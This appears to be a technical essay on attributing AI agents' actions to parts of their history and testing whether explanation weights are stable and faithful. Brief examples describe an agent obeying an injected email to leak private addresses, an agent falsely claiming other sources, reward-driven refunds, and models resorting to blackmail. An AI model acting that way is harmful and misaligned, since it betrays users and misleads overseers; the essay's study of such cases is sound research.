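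### Revealing the history piece by piece

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) want to explain an agent's actions even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In their opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high scores.

They split the history into components, each of which is one observation or one action. A component can be a user message, a thought, a tool call, a tool result or a memory. They then reveal the components to the model in order and record how likely it finds the action that the agent eventually took:

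gain of component i = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

The gains add up to the total change between the first component and the full history. They resemble the contributions in a Shapley value, but are computed only for the order in which the events occurred. If two messages carry the same information, the earlier one gets the credit.

The second stage scores the sentences within the components that have the highest gains. It adds two numbers, both calculated with the history up to and including that component:

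drop = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without the sentence)

hold = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | history)

The term for the unchanged history cancels in the sum, so the score is the action's log-probability given the sentence alone minus its log-probability given everything else. The score doesn't depend on how likely the action was with the real history. A lone sentence, without instructions or a conversation around it, is also an unusual input for an agent.

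Qian and colleagues applied the method to eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed. In one run, a tool retrieved an email containing instructions to ignore the agent's previous instructions and send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The email had the highest gain, and the injected instruction had the highest sentence score. In another run, the agent failed to find a report but still wrote a training manual about it, claiming to have used other sources. The user's request, which had described the report's findings, had the highest gain.

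Five people also marked the sentences they thought most likely contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept the sentences that all five had marked. The top-scored sentence was one of these in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for leave-one-out, which uses only the drop. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference probably comes from two items. The test doesn't cover the gains of whole components, and like the chess experts' markings, it measures agreement with people.

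### Revealing or removing

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the gains on a much larger set of 1,351 runs. Each run is labelled with the one component that mainly caused the agent's final behaviour. A language model helped produce the labels, and people reviewed them. The paper again compares the gain with leave-one-out, which here removes one component from the full history and measures how far the log-probability falls.

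The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's counts, is the success rate of a rule that always picks the component just before the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Runs | Gain | Leave-one-out | Always the last component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
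| Refusal for safety reasons | 409 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Overall, the gain does no better than a rule that ignores the model's probabilities, but it is clearly better on ordinary tasks.

The two methods give the last component the same raw score, apart from a division by the length of the action, because revealing that component last is the same comparison as removing it from the full history. Their rankings differ only because they score the earlier components differently. Among the refusals where the labelled component came last, leave-one-out ranked it first in 95 per cent of runs, but the gain ranked it first in only 18 per cent, so some earlier component must usually have had a larger gain. This is probably because the first messages establish the topic, which makes any relevant reply much more likely.

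This helps the gain in ordinary tasks, because the user's request tends to come early. Later steps repeat much of the request, so removing only the request changes little, just as switching off one of the two obstacle sensors changed nothing. When other components came between the labelled component and the action, the gain identified the labelled component in 47 per cent of these runs and leave-one-out in 12 per cent.

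Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations, which a single label can't represent.

### Several questions about one action

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object to the single label for a different reason. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, its policy may explain why the agent was allowed to cancel, while the user's request explains which reservation number the agent entered. Their benchmark, A³Bench, therefore contains 1,396 questions, each about one aspect of an action: which policy applied, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what led to unsafe behaviour.

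Their method uses small open models instead of the model that acted, because many deployed agents run on models whose internals outsiders can't access. It gives a small model a choice between the actual action and an alternative that lacks the aspect being explained, such as one that doesn't commit to the reservation number. Each token's score is the size of the slope of the difference between the two options, increased if the token is similar in meaning to the question. As in blackjack, comparing two actions removes influences they share. Liu and colleagues also swap the labels of the two options and average the results, because a model may favour one label.

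On 1,041 questions about runs of GPT-4.1, the methods ranked the correct source first this often:

| Scoring model | Gain | Leave-one-out | Gradient method with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The gain and leave-one-out don't depend on the question, so they give the same ranking for two questions about one action even if the correct sources differ. The results also depend heavily on the scoring model, and with Qwen the new method picks the top source less accurately than leave-one-out does.

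The complete system combines the three models and uses a fourth to settle disagreements. It found the source for 64.5 per cent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models given the same task, found it for 60.4 per cent. The system was much better on policies (86 against 54 per cent) and much worse on the origin of values (37 against 68 per cent). In one error, a ZIP code first appeared in a tool result and the agent used it in two address updates. When asked where the ZIP code in the second update came from, the system named the first update instead of the tool result. In most of its errors on such questions, it chose a later mention of the same information.

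Combining token scores into one score per message requires a choice similar to choosing a norm. Suppose one message has 400 tokens that score 0.1 each and another has 25 that score 0.5 each. The sums are 40 and 12.5, so the first message ranks higher. Liu and colleagues divide each sum by the square root of the number of tokens, which gives 2 and 2.5 and reverses the order. In a simpler version of their method, this division improved the ranking of sources for two of the scoring models and worsened it for Qwen.

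Liu and colleagues don't claim to identify causes inside the acting model. In a separate test where that model was open, some other models matched the labels better than the acting model did, although they reproduced its actions less often. Agreement with the labels therefore seems to reflect a sensible reading of the conversation, which may differ from what the agent's decision depended on.

### Deleting a message or replacing it

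The choice between deletion and replacement can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, an agent issues a refund with probability 0.60. Its history includes a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings and a tool result giving the order status the agent had requested. The scores are falls in log-probability, with shares in brackets.

| Piece of history | Refund probability after deletion | Score | Refund probability after neutral replacement | Score |
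|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 0.10 | 1.79 (0.72) | 0.50 | 0.18 (0.14) |
| Memory | 0.30 | 0.69 (0.28) | 0.20 | 1.10 (0.86) |

Deleting the tool result leaves the agent's request unanswered, so the agent would probably repeat the request before deciding anything. Replacing the result with a neutral one, such as "The order left the warehouse on Monday", tests whether the content mattered. The replacement score seems more useful to someone who wants to know why the customer got a refund, while the deletion score shows that the agent needed some answer before it would act.

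The division into components affects this too. Qian and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as two components, while Chen and colleagues treat them as one, so deletion removes both and leaves no unanswered request. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) does not remove steps, because removal would give the agent a history unlike those it normally sees. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a special mask token but warns that every masking method has weaknesses.

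Qian and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues compare ways of omitting text, either with each other or with gradients. None of their experiments compares deletion with neutral replacement for the same action, so it is unclear how often this choice would change the ranking in practice.

*Thought Branches* (2025) does compare kinds of replacement, though for sentences in a model's own reasoning. In its scenarios, the model may resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, barely changed how often the model did so. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The model often ignored or soon overwrote sentences that didn't fit. A low score after a handwritten replacement may therefore mean only that the new text was out of place. The neutral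 messages in the invented example could have the same problem.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took agents that had entered a wrong value and added the correct value to their history, either as a note beside the error or as an action the agent had already completed. The second form lowered the benchmark result from 50 per cent with the unedited history to 44 per cent, because the error was still in the environment. A score for "the correct value" would therefore depend on how the history presented it.

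### Reruns that differ by chance

Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so an agent can take different actions after the same history. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this randomness to measure how often the outcome is bad when a single decision is made again. The method keeps a recorded run up to some step, then repeatedly has the agent make that step's decision again with nothing changed and lets the run continue. On hosted services, some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests.

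A score based on reruns should come with a confidence interval. Suppose an agent issues a refund in 7 of 10 reruns with a message and in 5 of 10 without it. Wilson's formula, which Shah uses, gives 95 per cent intervals of 40–89 per cent and 24–76 per cent, so the message may have had no effect. With 70 and 50 refunds in 100 reruns each, the intervals are 60–78 and 40–60 per cent, which barely avoid overlapping. A ranking of a dozen messages based on ten reruns each would mostly reflect noise.

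Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the action's log-probability directly. That isn't always possible with models that run on a company's servers. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) has token log-probabilities for only some of its experiments. For the rest, it estimates probabilities by resampling and counts equivalent actions together, which also keeps differences in wording from being counted as different decisions.

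Causal Agent Replay explains the outcome of a whole run, such as whether a refund went out, rather than a single action. It scores the agent's decisions, not the messages it read. Resampling an early decision also resamples all later ones, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a run has three steps, and the refund depends only on step 2, where the agent chooses to issue it half the time. Resampling step 1 or step 2 avoids the refund in half the reruns, while resampling step 3 never does. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step whose effect interval excludes zero, which is step 2.

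This rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If a later step has a small effect, its interval may include zero after 20 reruns and exclude it after 2,000, which would move the blame to that step. Shah checked the method only on artificial models with known causes, where it found the decisive step. Finding which message led to the agent's decision at that step would still require scores for the components that came before that step.

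### The same token with another meaning

A log-probability score assumes that the action means the same thing before and after the perturbation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give an example from a text game in which the agent answers with the number of an option. When it meets a bear, option 2 is to hide. When it meets a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. The probabilities here are invented:

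| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it | 0.10 | Cautious | 0.50 |
| 2 | Hide | 0.60 | Face it | 0.10 |
| 3 | Run away | 0.30 | Cautious | 0.40 |

Replacing the bear with the lion leaves the agent's probability of being cautious at 0.90. It also lowers the log-probability of the token "2" by 1.79, which on its own would suggest a large change in behaviour.

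Counterfactual calculations normally keep the noise of the actual situation, which makes this worse. Earlier methods for language models infer the random numbers behind the chosen token and reuse them in the new situation, which favours the same token again. With the invented probabilities, this raises the chance of option 2 with the lion from 0.10 to 0.17, so having hidden from the bear would make the agent more likely to face the lion.

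Pona and colleagues instead give each action a meaning, such as cautious or brave, that depends on the situation. They infer the noise from the observed meaning, calculate which meaning is likely in the new situation, and convert it back into an action. In a test with 250 short biographies, they altered a model so that it would write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40 per cent of cases with the token-level method and in 4 per cent with theirs. The comparison favours their method, because they had chosen profession as the meaning to preserve. For text games, they report only individual examples.

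With feature weights, a simpler remedy is to add up the probabilities of all options with the same meaning, before and after the perturbation. Someone has to choose the categories. If hiding and running away both count as cautious, a message that makes the agent run instead of hide will have a weight of zero.

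## Testing whether the weights can be trusted

In most of the examples so far, the policy was simple enough to work out the correct feature weights by hand. With a neural network, nobody knows the correct feature weights in advance. Recalculating them with slightly different settings is not a reliable test of whether to trust them, because stable weights can be wrong and weights that change can be right.

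### Stability and faithfulness

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, reviewed the mathematical definitions that researchers use to judge explanations. They found that papers often use one word for different properties and different words for one property. Three properties matter here:

- Stability under settings is how little the weights change when someone alters δ, the norm or a random seed, while the agent and the state remain the same.
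- Stability between states is how little the weights change when the state changes slightly and the settings remain the same.
- Faithfulness is how well the weights report what the policy's output depends on.

Suppose a method gives humidity, crop weight and radiation a weight of one third each for every irrigation decision. These weights never change with the settings or the state, so the method is perfectly stable in both senses. But it is useless, because it would give the same weights for a policy that ignored humidity.

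One can test the scores' faithfulness by using them to predict something about the policy and then checking the prediction. In the irrigation example, the signed slopes are −0.60 for humidity and 2.11 for radiation. If both features rise by 0.01, the slopes predict that irrigation will increase by 0.0151, and the policy's formula gives 0.0152. If both rise by 0.1, the prediction is 0.151 and the formula gives 0.166. The slopes therefore describe the policy well near this state and less well further away.

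For the same reason, a faithful score has to change with δ if the policy is not linear. If the change in the action divided by δ equals the same number c for every upward step up to some size, then f(s + δ) = f(s) + cδ for all those steps, so the policy is linear over that range. Averaging the upward and downward steps can hide the score's dependence on δ, as it did for the radiation score.

Stability between states can also conflict with faithfulness. If the braking car's remaining distance is 1.01δ above the threshold, the distance's score is zero, and if it is 0.99δ above, the score is e/δ. One measure that Subhash and colleagues discuss divides the change in the explanation by the change in the state, and here it equals 50e/δ². This ratio grows without limit as the two states get closer together on either side of δ above the threshold. Yet both scores are correct about whether a step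 of δ would make the car brake.

In their review, Subhash and colleagues point out that if a model's output changes quickly, a faithful explanation of it may have to change quickly too. Explanations forced to be nearly the same for all nearby inputs will miss small changes that alter the model's prediction. An explanation can also be less stable than the model, as with the noisy slopes of many image classifiers. They therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping them faithful.

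### How much the settings matter for image classifiers

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, present what they describe as the first systematic study of how explanations depend on the settings of the method that produces them. They used 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers: standard versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and robust versions of both, trained to withstand small pixel changes chosen to mislead them.

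For each photograph, one setting of an explanation method was changed and the new map was compared with a reference map. The table gives their average similarity in SSIM, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages the output's gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area whose blurring removes the evidence for the predicted class.

| Method | Setting changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust ResNet |
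|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Number of copies, 50 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch | Patch width, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch | Patch width, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The LIME result is the most worrying because the differences between its maps are sampling noise. The seed only determines which combinations of patches LIME covers.

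The map depends on the width of the patch. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background. Patches up to 29 pixels wide produced a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the classifier. With a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the important area look bigger than the ball. The blank map is correct about small patches, but it is as easy to misread as the braking car's zero scores.

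These differences largely disappear from the averages that papers usually report, so a reproducible benchmark average doesn't show that the explanation of any one decision is reproducible. One accuracy measure compares the highlighted area with a human outline of the main object. For LIME on the standard ResNet, the average error was 0.30, and the error for a single image typically varied by 0.16 (one standard deviation) from seed to seed. If these variations are independent across images, the average over 1,735 images varies by only about 0.004.

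Explanations of the robust classifiers were generally more stable, and their accuracy varied 2.4 times less on average. But with the wide range of patch widths, the maps for the robust ResNet were less stable than those for the standard one, and LIME's advantage on the robust networks did not hold under all three similarity measures that Bansal and colleagues used. They suggest that training against changes to single pixels doesn't help when a method covers whole patches.

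Robust training also changes the model, so it doesn't make the explanation of the original model more reliable. It reduced accuracy on the standard test images from 69 to 51 per cent for GoogLeNet and from 76 to 56 per cent for ResNet.

Smoothing the explanation instead can make different networks' maps look more alike. As the number of copies in SmoothGrad increased, the maps for the standard ResNet became up to 1.4 times as similar to the unsmoothed maps for the robust one. Bansal and colleagues warn that a user could conclude that the two networks work alike. The networks may share some large-scale patterns that smoothing brings out, but greater stability alone doesn't show that they do.

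### A benchmark for agents

Saulières lists the lack of a unified way to compare methods as one of the main shortcomings of explainable reinforcement learning. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) try to provide a unified comparison for methods that score the features of a state. Four of their six environments have states that are lists of numbers: the lunar lander, a pole balanced on a cart, the game Flappy Bird, and a commercial basketball game with 520 numbers per state and 52 actions. The other two are the Atari games Breakout and Pong.

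The benchmark has four measures of fidelity, its term for faithfulness. Two of them replace the highest- or lowest-scoring features with zero and record how often the agent still takes the same action. If the scores are right, the agent should rarely do so when the highest-scoring features are zeroed, and often when the lowest-scoring ones are. The other two add a small amount of random noise to the highest- or lowest-scoring features and record how much the agent's output changes. Each result combines tests with different numbers of features.

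A fifth measure, of stability between states, is the largest relative change in the explanation for nearby states, divided by the relative change in the state.

These are the results for the lunar lander. The blur method comes from Greydanus and colleagues. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduce, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network.

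| Method | Same action, top features zero (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features zero (higher is better) | Output change, noise in top (higher is better) | Output change, noise in bottom (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.26 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.99 | 4.32 | 2.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.93 | 4.38 | 2.80 |
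| LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.18 | 3.76 | 2.87 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 6.41 |
| Blur | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.85 | 5.53 | 4.88 |

SARFA and the blur method rank features so poorly that reversing their rankings would improve all four fidelity results. Replacing the features they rank lowest affects the agent more than replacing those they rank highest. Xiong and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods have limitations and need a firmer theoretical basis.

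That conclusion seems too broad. LIME also perturbs the input, and it has the best results on both noise measures for the lander and the basketball game. In the basketball game, the agent keeps its action more often when the features ranked lowest by SARFA or blur are set to zero (0.71 and 0.69) than when those ranked lowest by the three gradient-based methods are (0.49 to 0.52).

The comparison also puts SARFA and blur at a disadvantage. Some methods produce negative scores, so Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both with and without the signs and kept the better result. SARFA and blur produce only positive scores, so their features were ranked only once. Every method also ran with the default settings of its original implementation, and the paper doesn't explain how blur was applied to an input of eight unrelated numbers. Without a test of several perturbation sizes, it is unclear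 whether the weak results come from the methods or from these settings.

Another problem with the stability measure is that it divides the change in each feature's score by the original score, so features that hardly matter can dominate the result. A rise from 0.001 to 0.010 counts as a relative change of 9, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 counts as 0.1. For the braking car, where most scores are exactly zero, the measure would be undefined at most steps. Dividing by the original score may partly explain why SARFA and blur score about 54 on the cart and pole, compared with 14 for integrated gradients.

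### Tests that perturb the input

All four fidelity measures change the agent's input, so they share some weaknesses with the methods they test. In the lunar lander, a state of all zeros describes a craft that rests upright on the pad although neither leg touches the ground. Replacing only the angle with zero changes little if the craft was already nearly upright, so the angle can seem unimportant, as humidity did when its reference value was zero.

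A test can also favour methods that resemble it. Xiong and colleagues say LIME does well on the noise measures because both LIME and the measures are based on the action being explained. They attribute TabularSHAP's only moderate results on these measures to the uncertainty that perturbations introduce. But TabularSHAP does best on the test that replaces features with zero, which is also a perturbation, and usually a much larger one.

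No test of faithfulness can avoid this objection entirely, because faithfulness concerns what the output depends on, and the direct way to find that out is to change the input and observe the output. The objection is therefore strongest against tests that rely on a single kind of change. A better test would use several kinds, including some not used to calculate the scores, and would take replacement values from recorded states rather than using zero. The Atari benchmark supports this, since its results depended on the colour of the cover.

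These tests also cannot show whether to use plain or counterfactual scores. For the braking car, such a test would count the high counterfactual score for distance travelled as a mistake, even though that score concerns the car's position, not the policy's inputs.

### Steadier than random numbers

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report an experiment on stability between states. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to land the lunar lander, and trained a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. A feature's importance is the average size of the slope of the predicted next state with respect to that feature. They then measured how much the importance scores varied across similar states.

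| Task | Variance of the causal scores | Variance of the random baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.003 | 0.076 | 96% |
| Lunar lander | 0.023 | 0.074 | 68% |

The average reduction in variance is 82 per cent, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, but the baseline can't support this conclusion. They describe it as random attribution that "assigns uniform importance to all features". If every feature always had the same importance, the baseline's variance would be zero and no reduction would be possible. The reported values suggest that the baseline draws random numbers between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. In that case, the experiment shows only that the scores vary less than random numbers, as the scores of almost any systematic method would.

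The scores also don't describe the policy. They are slopes of the network that predicts the next state, so two agents with opposite policies would get the same scores if they had the same prediction network and the averages covered the same states and actions. The pole's angle comes out as the most important feature in the cart task because it strongly affects what happens next. An agent that ignored the angle could get the same result. The correlation of 0.9997 between predicted and actual states in this task is evidence that the network has learned the physics, not that its slopes explain the agent's choice.

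A more informative experiment would compare these scores with plain perturbation scores of the same policy. Repeating the calculation for a second agent that uses different features would also show whether the explanation changes to match.

### What a changed weight can mean

When a weight changes with the settings, the reason for the change determines whether it is a problem. The table gives six common reasons.

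| Reason | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | All scores change by the same factor | Compare ratios and ranks, which are unaffected |
| The policy behaves differently at another scale | The change recurs in every repeat, and the perturbed states are realistic | Keep both results and state δ |
| A different question | The norm or the measured output has changed | Keep both results and name the question each one answers |
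| An impossible state | The perturbed state is unlike any the agent encounters | Discard the result or take a smaller step |
| A wrong causal model | Counterfactual scores change with another plausible model, but plain scores don't | Give the range over plausible models, or use the plain score |
| Sampling noise | Scores differ when nothing has changed | Repeat more often, and don't rank features whose intervals overlap widely |

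Rescaling is harmless only if it affects every feature equally, so one has to fix the units first.

If the weights change with the perturbation scale, this limits what one can conclude from the measurements but doesn't make them less trustworthy. If humidity ranks first for small steps and radiation for large ones, both results may be correct, but the claim that "humidity matters most" is incomplete because it omits the step size. The same applies when one changes the norm, switches from actions to Q-values, or switches from plain to counterfactual perturbations.

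Impossible states, wrong causal models and sampling noise are reasons to distrust the weights. Their effects can look like a real property of the policy, particularly for large steps. If the ranking changes at a large δ, the policy may have a threshold there, or the network may be responding to an input unlike anything in its training. If the records contain similar states and the agent acted in them as the calculation predicts, the threshold is probably real.

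One change can also have several causes, as with the higher peak and narrower window that a smaller δ produced for the braking car.

### A procedure for one decision

The following procedure shows how far an explanation of a single decision depends on the settings:

1. Fix the units. Express each feature as a fraction of a stated range, and measure each output in a unit that matters, such as engine power.
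2. Calculate the responses for several values of δ, from the smallest realistic change to the largest that still gives a plausible state. Keep the upward and downward steps separate, with their signs.
3. Apply the L1, L2 and L∞ norms to the stored responses.
4. Compare the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree.
5. Report the range of each weight and every change in the ranking, with the setting at which it occurs.

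A plain perturbation of the lunar lander's six continuous features, with five step sizes in both directions, takes 60 runs of the policy, and the legs take two more. If the agent chooses its actions at random, repeating the unchanged decision first shows how much the output varies by chance.

Suppose the procedure gives these results for four of the lander's features, with steps of 1 per cent of each feature's range. The two response columns show the change in engine power divided by δ. The responses to upward and downward steps agree.

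| Feature | Main engine | Side engines | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Horizontal velocity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Angular velocity | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under L1, the order is angle, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, angular velocity. Under L∞, it is angle, vertical velocity, angular velocity, horizontal velocity. Kendall's tau compares every pair of features:

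tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

Four features make six pairs. The angle ranks above the other three features under both norms, and vertical velocity ranks above angular velocity under both, so four pairs agree. Horizontal velocity ranks above vertical and angular velocity under L1 but below them under L∞, so two pairs disagree. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

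This is weak agreement. Of the 24 possible orders of four features, nine agree with a given ranking at least this well, so two random rankings would agree this well 37.5 per cent of the time. With so few features, reporting which pairs changed places is more useful than giving tau alone.

Tau also counts every pair of features equally. Suppose an upward step of 10 per cent in vertical velocity makes the agent brake much harder, raising that feature's score to 1.10 under all three norms while the other scores stay the same. Vertical velocity then overtakes the angle to rank first. Under L∞, only this pair has changed places compared with the 1 per cent step, so tau is 0.67. That is higher than the 0.33 between L1 and L∞, although a change in first place matters more to most readers than a change further down. Any change in first place therefore needs to be reported separately, and testing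 more steps between 1 and 10 per cent would show where it happens.

Tau is uninformative if all the scores are zero, as they are for the braking car at step 100, because there is no ranking to compare. The useful result is then the largest δ that left the action unchanged.

How well readers would understand such a report is a separate question, and Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning tested their method with users. A single chart would hide the disagreements, so describing them in words seems safer. For the lander, the report could read: "For small changes, the angle has the most influence on the engines, with 37 to 40 per cent of the total weight, depending on the norm. If the vertical velocity were higher by a tenth of its range, it would have the most influence, with 36 to 42 per cent. The order of the other features depends on the norm."
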